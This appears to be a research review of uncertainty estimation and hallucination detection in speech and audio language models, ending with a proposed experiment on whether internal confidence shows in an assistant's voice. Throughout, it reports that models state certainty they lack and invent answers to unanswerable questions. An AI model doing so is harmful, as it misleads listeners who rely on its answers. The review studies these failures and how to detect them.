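| Semantic entropy, counting options | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Predictive entropy, divided by length | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.62 | 0.71 |

A hallucination here is a fluent answer with no basis in the recording. The best method on the two tests in the last column varied with the model. P(True) ranged from 0.44, worse than guessing, to 0.89.

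Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, ranked the measures differently. They ran four models on five multiple-choice tests and told the models to give the letter of their answer first. The probability of the most likely first token had the best average AUROC, at 0.740. Entropy over all possible first tokens reached 0.735, and counting the options in ten sampled answers reached 0.708. Asking the model whether the audio supported its answer scored only 0.596.

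The two studies' results on token probabilities conflict less than their rankings suggest, because the studies measured those probabilities differently. Kuan and colleagues combined the probabilities of every token in an answer, so having several ways to phrase the same answer could raise the measured uncertainty. Grace and Wang measured the probability only at the token where the model chooses an option.

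They disagree more about asking the model to check its own answer. For the larger Qwen2.5-Omni on the same test, MMAU, Kuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for P(True), while Grace and Wang report 0.58 and 0.59 for two similar questions. Grace and Wang call one of these P(IK), for "I know", although they ask it after the model has answered. The wording of the questions is one likely reason for the large difference.

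Some of the results may also reflect where the right answer is listed. AQUA-Bench, which tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, always places the option to abstain last. When Grace and Wang moved the correct answer around, Audio Flamingo 3 chose it 20% of the time when it was last and 55% of the time when it was in other positions. The same model was only 18% accurate in Kuan and colleagues' test, so its high AUROC for P(True) there (0.89) may partly reflect a tendency to avoid the last option.

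Without answer options, the models' average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%, but uncertainty still predicted errors. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.697, and the entropy of the least certain token in the answer had 0.694. First-token entropy predicted errors less well, because a free answer often begins with words such as "The speaker" that don't indicate which answer the model will give.

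To see where the uncertainty came from, Grace and Wang removed either the question or the audio from the multiple-choice tests. Removing the question lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and the AUROC by 0.010, presumably because answer choices such as "a dog barking" and "a car horn" make the question obvious. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and the AUROC by 0.101. The models became somewhat less certain without the audio, but their uncertainty was less useful for finding errors.

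Even so, first-token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.63 without the audio. Some of the signal therefore comes from the text, and a probe could pick it up without any information about the recording. A probe study of an audio model should include this no-audio control.

Even when an uncertainty score is usable, the model itself may not be able to use it. When Grace and Wang told models their own scores and asked them to revise their answers, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points.

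### Questions the recording does not answer

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states predict that a model will invent an answer when the recording contains none. The test used 51 recordings of 40 people reading encyclopedia passages aloud, cut to 30 seconds, the most Qwen2-Audio can process. The 376 questions were written by people for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Of these, 141 had an answer in the recording and 235 did not, although the question writers had tried to make those 235 look answerable.

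With an ordinary request, Qwen2-Audio gave a substantive answer to 94% of the unanswerable questions. Telling it to use only the audio, and to say so if the information was missing, reduced this to 70%. The model hardly ever refused to answer a question that could be answered from the recording.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each unanswerable question and calculated the share that gave a substantive answer, counting every such answer as wrong. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from hidden states computed before the model began its response. They put all questions about the same passage in either the training set or the test set. A split that ignored passages could give an AUROC near 1.0 where this grouped split gave about 0.5.

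They tried four layers of the language model and four ways of choosing or averaging positions.

| Position of the hidden state | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| Average over text positions | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.747 |
| Average over all positions | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Average over audio positions | 0.319 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

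The best AUROC was 0.773 (95% confidence interval 0.671 to 0.863). Semantic entropy over the same ten responses had an AUROC of 0.506 (0.405 to 0.600), no better than guessing. For 92% of the questions, all ten responses received the same verdict, so there was little disagreement for a sampling method to detect.

The useful signal was at the last position of the prompt and, to a lesser extent, in the average over the text. Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the risk lies in how the model combines the question with the recording, not in how it encodes the recording. The failure at the audio positions may have a simpler cause. If the audio comes before the question in the prompt, its hidden states can't contain anything about the question, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The four or five unanswerable questions about a typical recording would then have the same audio vectors.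 Vocal style, by contrast, was easy to read at Qwen2-Audio's audio positions, so a search for both vocal style and risk has to cover the audio positions as well as the end of the prompt.

The exact score is uncertain. Only 25 of the 235 questions were negative cases, which the model tended not to answer, so a few of them could change the AUROC noticeably. The 0.773 is also the best of 16 configurations, but selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. The last prompt position scored between 0.73 and 0.77 at all three deeper layers, and earlier work on text models had led the researchers to expect the middle layers to do well.

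The comparison with semantic entropy is less informative than it looks, because entropy is low both when a model declines to answer ten times and when it repeats the same invention ten times, so it could hardly separate the two. Nesterenko and colleagues also say that the model fabricates the same answer each time, but the verdicts don't show this, because ten different inventions would all count as substantive answers. First-token probability, the strongest measure for Grace and Wang, would have been a better test of whether the hidden states contain something that the output doesn't.

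The probe would need to be tested on answerable questions before it could be used to stop invented answers. The researchers trained and tested it only on unanswerable ones, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising which questions were answerable. Qwen2-Audio answered almost every answerable question, so the probe might give those high scores too, and a system that blocked high scores would then block correct answers. The study shows that the probe can predict from hidden states whether the model will answer an unanswerable question before it does so, but not that it can distinguish a justified answer from an invented one.

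### How synthetic speech reversed a conclusion

Nesterenko and colleagues had first interpreted the failure differently. Their initial test used 100 questions, most of them written by a language model, about passages read by a text-to-speech system. For comparison, they had Whisper transcribe the recordings and a text model, Qwen2.5, answer from the transcripts.

When instructed to flag missing information, the pipeline invented answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 17.5% of them and also refused to answer 62% of the answerable questions. Since the pipeline could identify what was missing from the same audio, the results suggested that Qwen2-Audio recognised the words but failed to reason about them.

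This difference disappeared on the human recordings, where the pipeline invented answers to 68% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 70%. To find out why, the researchers asked the same questions about human and synthetic recordings of 26 passages. The table shows how often each system invented an answer to the 126 unanswerable questions.

| System | Instruction to admit missing information | Synthetic speech | Human speech |
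|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | No | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Yes | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | No | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | Yes | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The questions were identical, so they can't explain the change from 11.1% to 65.9%. Synthetic speech is easier to transcribe, and Whisper made errors on the human recordings, such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario". The pipeline's apparent ability to abstain at the right times depended on an unusually accurate transcript.

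For Qwen2-Audio, the source of the speech made no significant difference, but the questions seem to have mattered a great deal. On synthetic speech, its rate of invented answers was 17.5% with model-written questions and 78.6% with human-written ones. This comparison is less controlled because the passages and recording lengths also changed.

All the synthetic speech came from one system, so the effect may be larger or smaller with other systems. The result is still a warning for probe studies, which often use synthetic speech because it is cheap and easy to control. A probe trained on clean voices and obvious questions may learn a distinction that rarely appears in real calls. The researchers trained and tested their probe only on human recordings.

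### Detecting errors through attention

Transcription errors are closer to uncertainty about what was said. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) looks for them in the attention weights of Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral-3B. When a model produces a token, each attention head gives every earlier position a weight, which determines how much the head draws on that position. During accurate transcription, the weights of some heads move steadily through the recording, but in hallucinated passages they can fall back to its beginning.

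The researchers computed four numbers for every head at each step and averaged them over the transcript. The most useful one by itself was the audio ratio:

audio ratio = A(audio) / ( A(audio) + A(text written so far) )

where A is the total weight on those positions. The other three measure how similar the weights on the audio are from one step to the next, how spread out those weights are, and how spread out the weights on the text prompt are. A logistic regression then predicted hallucinations from these numbers.

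The table compares the best attention-based classifier with the best simple measure of uncertainty in the output. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare errors. Random guessing would score roughly the share of errors in the data, which is about 3% for parliamentary speech, 16% to 21% for phone calls and 5% for translation.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio, output | Qwen2-Audio, attention | Voxtral-3B, output | Voxtral-3B, attention |
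|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary speech | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Phone calls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Translation, after training on translation | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The transcription classifiers were trained on parliamentary speech, and their advantage shrank or disappeared on noisy phone calls. For Qwen2-Audio, they flagged 67% to 79% of the call transcripts as hallucinated, but only 21% were. The main problem was calibration, because the classifiers still ranked the transcripts reasonably well but a threshold that suited clear speech was wrong for phone calls.

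Classifiers trained on transcription failed almost completely on translation, with scores of 0.15 and 0.08. This resembles the limited transfer between tasks in text models. The labels are also imperfect, because Waldendorf and colleagues used an automatic rule to label most transcripts, and it found only 44% of the hallucinations that people identified in a sample.

### Whisper's invented transcripts

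Whisper sometimes hallucinates fluent sentences that nobody said, especially when a recording contains only noise or silence. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end-of-text token in the decoder, the half of Whisper that writes the transcript. The best probe, at layer 22, identified hallucinations with 93.4% accuracy.

Hallucinations within real speech are harder to detect. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) used 3,611 transcripts from Whisper large-v3, about 24% of which human annotators had marked as containing invented text. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82 in the middle of the 32-layer decoder. Averaging hidden states over the whole transcript worked better than taking the largest values, which suggests that a hallucination shifts the hidden states throughout the transcript rather than only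 briefly.

A larger classifier that read the hidden states in sequence did better. The paper reports its test AUROC as 0.850 in the results table but 0.876 in the text, and the latter matches the cross-validation result. Its F1 was 0.62, compared with only 0.24 for a classifier using Whisper's own checks, such as its average token probability and its estimate of whether anyone is speaking. This is better evidence than most text studies provide that hidden states add information beyond the output, although part of the gain may come from the more powerful classifier.

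A text-based classifier performed as well as the hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.878. However, it needed the correct transcript for comparison, which is unavailable in ordinary use. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.900. Most of the errors that every method missed were single words such as "was" or "the".

Signs of possible hallucination also appear in Whisper's encoder, before the model writes any text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, probed the encoder on recordings of noise and everyday sounds, and the final layers predicted hallucinations best. However, they labelled a recording as a hallucination whenever Whisper's own thresholds let it pass as speech, without checking the transcript. The probe therefore predicts whether Whisper classifies a recording as speech,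 which is not quite the same as predicting whether it invents text.

They also changed ten sparse-autoencoder features that separated the two groups in the last encoder layer of Whisper large-v3. This reduced the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech from 87% to 29%. The error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%, but on one Chinese corpus it rose from 11% to 39%, partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese. Whisper therefore uses the decodable information in its encoder, at least to determine whether to treat a sound as speech.

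*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) compares non-speech recordings for which Whisper produced text with those for which it produced none, then removes the directions associated with invented text from the decoder's hidden states. It makes this change only when Whisper already assigns a high probability to there being no speech, in order to protect ordinary transcription.

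## Testing whether a model's confidence reaches its voice

Probes can predict from hidden states whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and steering experiments show that changing hidden states can alter how a voice sounds. No published study appears to have measured both a speech model's internal confidence in an answer and the prosody of that answer. Work on uncertainty in audio language models, such as Grace and Wang's, scores written answers, and the steering experiments vary emotion rather than confidence. An assistant may say "platform nine" just as firmly when its internal confidence is 40% as when it is 95%.

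### Where a link could exist

In an assistant with a separate text-to-speech stage, the language model's confidence can affect the voice only through the text. The words "platform nine" sound the same, apart from random variation, however uncertain the model was. If the model writes "Uh, I think it's platform nine", the voice will probably sound unsure, but it would also sound unsure if a person had typed that sentence.

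A speech module can also receive hidden states. In the spoken dialogue model described in *Empathy Omni* (2025), the speech decoder receives each token of the reply and the language model's last hidden state, the one that produced the token. The model calculates its token probabilities from that state, so the decoder's input contains information about how probable "nine" was as well as the word itself.

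Other designs differ in what they pass to the speech module. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model (about 0.1 billion active parameters) whose speech module takes a hidden state from a middle layer. Qwen2.5-Omni's speech module also receives hidden states for the reply. Qwen3-Omni's receives the reply only as text, along with hidden states for incoming audio and images. A noisy question could still affect Qwen3-Omni's voice through the audio states, but doubt that arises while the model is writing its answer can't reach the voice through hidden states. Moshi produces both the words and the sound from one hidden state.

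A decoder may receive information about confidence without using it. The *Empathy Omni* decoder learns to produce recorded speech from the correct text and its hidden states. If the recorded speakers sounded equally firm on likely and unlikely words, the training data contain no link between probability and tone for the decoder to learn. Ordinary conversation might contain one. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which hesitations signal that something unfamiliar or hard to name is coming. A decoder trained on such speech could learn to slow down before improbable words, but it would still sound firm on a false answer that the model rated as highly probable.

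The format of the training data also affects whether a model connects context with prosody. In *ProsodyLM*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 on 29,900 hours of audiobooks. They wrote each sentence as text followed by five numbers per word, giving the average length of its speech sounds and its pitch range, median pitch, pitch slope and loudness, with pause lengths in between. The language model generates these numbers, and a decoder turns them into sound.

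ProsodyLM changed the pitch of a quotation depending on whether the text said that the character spoke "in a high voice" or "in a low voice". The change was three to ten times as large as in two versions that used the same text model and audiobooks but other kinds of speech token. ProsodyLM also learned to raise its pitch on a word that corrects a misunderstanding and to lower it afterwards. Results with the other tokens were much weaker, so a route from context to prosody doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

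Qian and colleagues did not test confidence. Audiobook narrators act out their characters' doubts, so a model trained on audiobooks might learn to sound unsure when the text expresses doubt, whether or not its own answers are reliable.

### When the model starts to speak

Martins and colleagues list a longer delay before answering among the signs of doubt in human speech. Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, determine this delay themselves. At each 80-millisecond step, Moshi produces either a piece of text or a padding token that stands for silence. If the chance of starting to speak is *s* at every step, then

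average wait = 80 ms / *s*

A chance of 0.2 gives an average wait of 0.4 seconds, and a chance of 0.1 gives 0.8 seconds.

A model that is unsure of its answer won't necessarily take longer to give it. Suppose the padding token has a probability of 0.8. A confident model could put the remaining 0.2 on "nine", while an uncertain one could split it equally between "nine" and "five". Both would wait 0.4 seconds on average. Delay would reflect confidence only if the model had learned to make padding more likely when it was unsure of the answer.

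In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) developed a way to record the data such a test needs. They had two copies of Moshi talk to each other about booking a medical appointment, in 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each. At every step, they saved the last-layer hidden state of each copy's main network. They also marked when each stretch of speech began and ended, counting 80 milliseconds of silence as a break.

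Riera and colleagues mainly measured how closely the two copies' hidden states matched over time. CKA similarity peaked at about 0.5 for nearly simultaneous states and fell when they added noise to the channel. They also trained probes to predict when a stretch of speech would end and whether the same speaker would continue. Each probe used only hidden states from before a cut-off, which they moved back by up to 1.92 seconds. Performance stayed above chance even at the longest gap. They consider these results optimistic because every conversation started from the same prompt, so a probe could learn the prompt's usual timing.

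Riera and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their method would need little change to do so. A researcher could save Moshi's hidden states from the end of a question to the first word of the reply, then check whether a correctness probe's score at the end of the question predicts the delay before the reply. Riera and colleagues also lowered the padding token's score by a fixed amount, which made the models speak earlier. The same adjustment would let listeners compare the same answer after different delays.

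But delay has many other causes. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) reports that a system built from separate transcription, language and speech programs took 8.8 seconds to say its first word, while Ultravox, another system, took 3.9 seconds. Ultravox was faster largely because, in 88% of cases, it said something like "Let me check on that" before using an external tool. The system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* gives spoken progress reports while it reasons, so even a long computation may produce little silence.

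Full-duplex models can also start too early. In *When Intent Arrives Late* (2026), Moshi and three other models sometimes began to respond before the user had given the information they needed, and did so more often when that information came later. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) found that models spoke far more reliably in response to being addressed or to silence than in response to a false statement or a hazard. A model may therefore answer quickly because it detected a pause, so a confidence test should analyse delay separately from the sound of the answer.

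### How well hedges track confidence

The closest evidence about expressed confidence comes from the wording of text models, where hedges such as "I think" and "probably" convey uncertainty, as a hesitant tone does in speech.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how sure an answer's wording sounds with how consistently the model gives that answer. They split each answer into claims. For each claim, a language model rated the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. The researchers then generated 20 more answers and took the share consistent with the claim as its confidence. The score for an answer is

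faithfulness = 1 − average of | decisiveness − confidence |

Suppose an assistant says, "The train leaves at nine, possibly from platform five." The claim about the time has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, and the claim about the platform has a decisiveness of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.7. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Across 16 models and 10 sets of questions, the models' wording largely failed to match their confidence. Ordinary instructions to express uncertainty helped only a little, but prompts that encouraged models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, so at least part of the problem lies in how models express confidence. Methods that align confidence with accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse.

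This measure relies on what hedges mean to people. A model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still be consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They defined the confidence behind a hedge as

confidence(hedge) = average confidence of the sentences that contain it

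where a sentence's confidence is the share of further answers that don't contradict it. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more marker. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Spread between hedges | Error on the same task | Error on a different task | Rank agreement across tasks | Rank agreement without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
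| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' confidence values divided by their mean. At a mean of 0.80, a spread of 0.20 is a standard deviation of 0.16, which means many hedges stand for almost the same confidence. The error columns show the difference between a hedge's average confidence on one set of questions and the confidence of single sentences on new questions. This error is usually larger when the task changes.

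Much of the apparent consistency in how models rank their hedges across tasks comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B drops from 0.88 to 0.27. If a speech model has the same weakness, its voice might distinguish sure from unsure but convey little about the degrees of confidence in between.

Hedges also predict errors poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by their wording was only 0.56. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found large differences among five commercial models. Some used strengthening phrases more with correct answers and weakening phrases more with wrong ones, while others did the reverse.

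Internal confidence can still influence what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when four text models abstain from answering. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated confidence score. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention. A model may therefore act on its confidence while expressing it badly, so its voice needs to be tested separately.

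### Assertion by default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) examined how the text model Qwen3-4B comes to hedge, using 450 short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there.

When the answer was uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with ordinary wording and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly gave the top score in 80% of cases.

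The researchers looked for the cause using transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reproduce what part of a layer computes using a few active features. They searched for features that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed the model towards the matching words. Features specific to uncertainty supplied most of the push towards "might" and "could", while features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to words such as "is". Qwen3-4B therefore seems to assert by default and to have a small group of features that can override this.

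Intervening on the features supported this account. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features in correctly hedged answers lowered the share that expressed uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features did not change answers that expressed certainty, and suppressing random features had no effect either. When the researchers amplified the uncertainty features to 2.5 times their normal strength in 34 wrongly certain answers, 32 became hedged.

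Setting the same features to three times their normal strength turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know" but corrected only 1 of 241 confidence ratings. Numerical ratings may depend on other parts of the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes overstated confidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing ten of them greatly improved calibration.

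With the stories, Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified the features only in answers they already knew to be wrong. When they amplified the features for questions about probable and improbable events, without selecting wrong answers, some answers about probable events became less certain. A system that always amplified the features might therefore hedge correct answers too. The stories also test what follows from given facts rather than what the model has learned, which a question about a river in Leeds would test. Still, the result raises the possibility that a speech module also sounds firm by default unless particular features make it hesitate, and that low confidence might not be enough to activate them.

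### Fixing the words

A direct test needs answers with the same words but different levels of confidence. One way to get these is to ask questions whose answers are whole numbers from one to nine. "How many legs does a spider have?" and "How many kings called Edward have reigned in England since 1066?" both have the answer eight, but a model will probably be more confident about the spider. The researcher fixes the start of the reply as "The answer is" and lets the model supply the number.

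The questions must not sound different depending on how confident the model is expected to be. ProsodyLM copied pitch and speed from earlier speech in a conversation, and other models may do the same. All the questions should therefore be read in the same neutral voice or given to the model as text. Easy and hard questions should also cover the same topics, since a model might sound more solemn about medicine than about football.

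Qwen2.5-Omni is a good candidate because its speech module receives hidden states for the reply. Qwen3-Omni is a useful comparison because its speech module doesn't receive them. MiniMind-O takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but a model of its size may answer too few questions correctly for its confidence to vary much.

The confidence score comes from a correctness probe, which the researcher trains on one set of questions, chooses a layer for on a second set and applies to a third, without looking at the voice. If the probe's AUROC on the third set is close to 0.5, there is no usable measure of confidence and the experiment should stop. The probability of the chosen number is a second score, because the probe may add little to it.

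### Measuring the voice

The main outcome should be how certain the answers sound to listeners. They hear only the answer, such as "The answer is eight", and rate it from "very hesitant" to "very confident". If they heard the question, they could judge its difficulty instead of the voice. They also shouldn't know whether the answer was correct or whether the researcher had changed anything in the model.

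Acoustic measurements help explain the ratings. The main candidates to measure are silence, speaking rate, final pitch slope, pitch variability and loudness at the beginning. The five word-level measures used by Qian and colleagues can show whether a change falls on the number itself. Stokes and colleagues report that cues to confidence work the same way in synthetic and human speech, so measures from studies of people are a reasonable start. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that pooled reference ranges can hide differences related to sex, age and emotional tone, so each answer should be compared with others in the same voice.

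Naming the listener rating as the main outcome in advance avoids the false positives that can come from testing several acoustic measures separately.

The analysis is a regression:

rating = a(number) + b · confidence + c · question length + d(topic) + error

Each number has its own constant, a(number), which accounts for the word's usual sound, length and frequency. The coefficient b is how much the rating changes with confidence when the other terms stay the same.

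A second round should use open answers, because real assistants say more than numbers. The regression should include terms for the answer's length in syllables and the frequency of its words. Rare names are harder to pronounce and often belong to harder questions, so without these terms, a stumble over a rare name could look like doubt. The researcher can also ask the model to repeat each answer as a plain sentence, without the question, and subtract this version's rating from the original's. The difference is less likely to come from the words.

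### How many answers the test needs

Measurement noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is. If the true correlation is ρ, and the confidence score and the listener ratings have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = ρ · √( r₁ · r₂ )

A true correlation of 0.3 is a fairly ambitious guess, since Pon-Barry and Shieber found a correlation of only 0.42 between how sure people felt and how sure they sounded. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the confidence score and 0.8 for the ratings, the measured correlation would be 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19.

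The number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the 5% level is approximately

*n* = ( (1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*) )² + 3

For *r* = 0.19, this gives just over 215 answers. With perfect measurements, the correlation would stay at 0.3 and 85 answers would be enough. The answers must be to different questions, because repeated recordings of one answer aren't independent. Each extra term in the regression requires roughly one more answer.

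More listeners make the ratings more reliable. If the agreement of 0.45 among Pon-Barry and Shieber's listeners is taken as the reliability of one listener, the mean rating from five listeners has a reliability of 0.80. Machine voices that all say the same sentence may differ less, which would make agreement harder. If one listener's reliability were 0.20, the researcher would need 16 listeners per answer to reach 0.80.

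A test with 215 answers can detect a moderate link but can't rule out a small one. If the observed correlation is zero, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.13 in each direction. After correcting for noise, the true correlation could still be up to about 0.21. With 2,000 answers, that limit falls to about 0.07. Researchers could start with 215 answers and run the larger study only if the result is unclear or a developer wants to claim that no link exists.

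### Changing confidence and listening for the effect

Even a clear correlation between confidence and voice could come from the questions, for example if hard ones cause both low confidence and a duller tone. Swapping hidden states in Qwen2.5-Omni is the most direct way to check. The researcher picks two questions that the model answered with "eight", one with high confidence and one with low. The speech module then speaks the high-confidence answer while receiving the hidden states from the low-confidence one. The text is identical, and both sets of hidden states occurred naturally. Swaps between two equally confident answers show how much swapping itself disturbs the voice.

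Steering tests whether a particular direction in the hidden states affects the voice. The researcher computes a difference-of-means vector v (correct answers minus wrong ones) from a separate set of questions, then adds or subtracts it while the model speaks the fixed sentence. The steering should be weak enough to keep the hidden states within the range that occurs in ordinary answers. As a manipulation check, the researcher should also confirm that adding v raises the probe's score and reduces hedging when the model is free to choose its words.

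One control is to steer with several random directions of the same length as v. Another uses emotion directions, because v could contain vocal energy or happiness, both of which may make a voice sound more certain. The researcher should repeat the test after removing v's component along each emotion direction. If the effect disappears, confidence and emotion may share a direction, or v may only have been an emotion vector. Emotion directions also test whether the steering method works. If steering towards sadness doesn't change the voice, a failure to change perceived certainty is only weak evidence that the model's confidence doesn't affect its voice.

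The researcher should separately test a direction for expressed uncertainty, computed from hedged and unhedged answers to equally hard questions. If this direction made the voice hesitant but v didn't, the voice would be following the model's tendency to hedge, which the studies of wording suggest is only loosely connected to its confidence.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Confidence predicts the ratings, and both swapping and steering change them more than the controls do | Supports a link from internal confidence to the voice |
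| Confidence predicts the ratings, but the interventions have no effect | Open: the questions may influence both, or the interventions may miss the route |
| The interventions change the ratings, but confidence doesn't predict them | The route exists, but the model makes little use of it in ordinary answers |
| No effect in a large study, although the probe predicts errors and emotion directions change the voice | Refutes a link of useful size in that model |
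| No effect, and the probe or the emotion directions also fail | Open: the test couldn't have detected a link |

A result in Qwen2.5-Omni would not show whether confidence reaches the voice in other models. If Qwen3-Omni spoke the same fixed words and showed an equally strong correlation, the hidden states for the reply couldn't explain it, and the researcher would have to look for hints in the audio states or the questions.

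### Whether a voice should sound unsure

Speech may make answers more believable, which is one reason to give listeners an audible sign of doubt. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people rated answers from what appeared to be a language model. Everyone saw the same text, but those who also heard a synthetic voice rated the information as more accurate. The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers.

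Speech can also affect decisions. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) gave 218 people temperature forecasts and asked them whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and leaving an icy road unsalted cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt when the chance of freezing was at least a third. People who heard the forecast made more risky decisions than those who saw a chart. The listeners were also slightly more confident than people who read the same words (85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100).

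The experiment found no significant differences among its six voices in decision quality or trust. This is weak evidence against expressing doubt through the voice, because every voice slowed down on the same hedging words, so the experiment did not compare a sure delivery with an unsure one. It remains unclear whether callers would act more carefully if they heard hesitation.

Hesitation doesn't always make a machine seem less capable. Jacka and colleagues had 56 people play a picture-naming game with a synthetic voice that either spoke fluently or began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Ratings of the two voices' competence and dependability were similar before the game, but afterwards only the fluent voice's ratings had dropped. By contrast, *Pardon my disfluency*, by Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, reports that earlier research on human speakers found that disfluencies damage listeners'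 judgements of them. Jacka and colleagues measured general impressions of the voice, not whether people believed individual answers.

Hesitation could also make an assistant sound dishonest. Goupil and colleagues found that nearly the same vocal patterns signal doubt and lying, and that the situation affects whether listeners hear doubt or dishonesty. A caller asking about a train might take a hesitant "platform nine" as honest doubt, but hear evasion if an answer about hidden fees were delivered the same way.

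The more serious risk is a voice that hesitates convincingly at the wrong moments. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hesitates on 20 chosen at random. On average, 16 of the 20 hesitant answers will be right and 16 of the 80 fluent ones will be wrong. A caller who relies on the voice would doubt those correct answers and believe the wrong ones more firmly than if the voice had never varied. Training a voice to imitate human hesitation could produce this result, because it rewards natural-sounding doubt whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong.

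A voice that follows internal confidence would still reproduce the probe's errors. A probe that works on trivia may fail on questions about a noisy recording, and a model may have high confidence in an answer that is wrong every time. Explicit words can give the reason for the doubt. Unlike a rising pitch on "nine", the sentence "I heard either five or nine" lets the caller know what to repeat.

Developers would therefore do better to improve the wording first and then match the voice to it. Kirkland and colleagues suggest using filled pauses for large changes in perceived certainty and pitch and speed for finer ones, so the tools for this matching already exist. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements holds up better. This gives some reason to expect that callers would accept honest doubt.

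Before releasing a voice that hesitates, a developer should have listeners rate its answers to new questions and calculate how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The developer should then repeat the test with the same voice's hesitations shuffled among the answers. If the original's AUROC is no higher than the shuffled version's, the hesitations don't help callers tell which answers to doubt.
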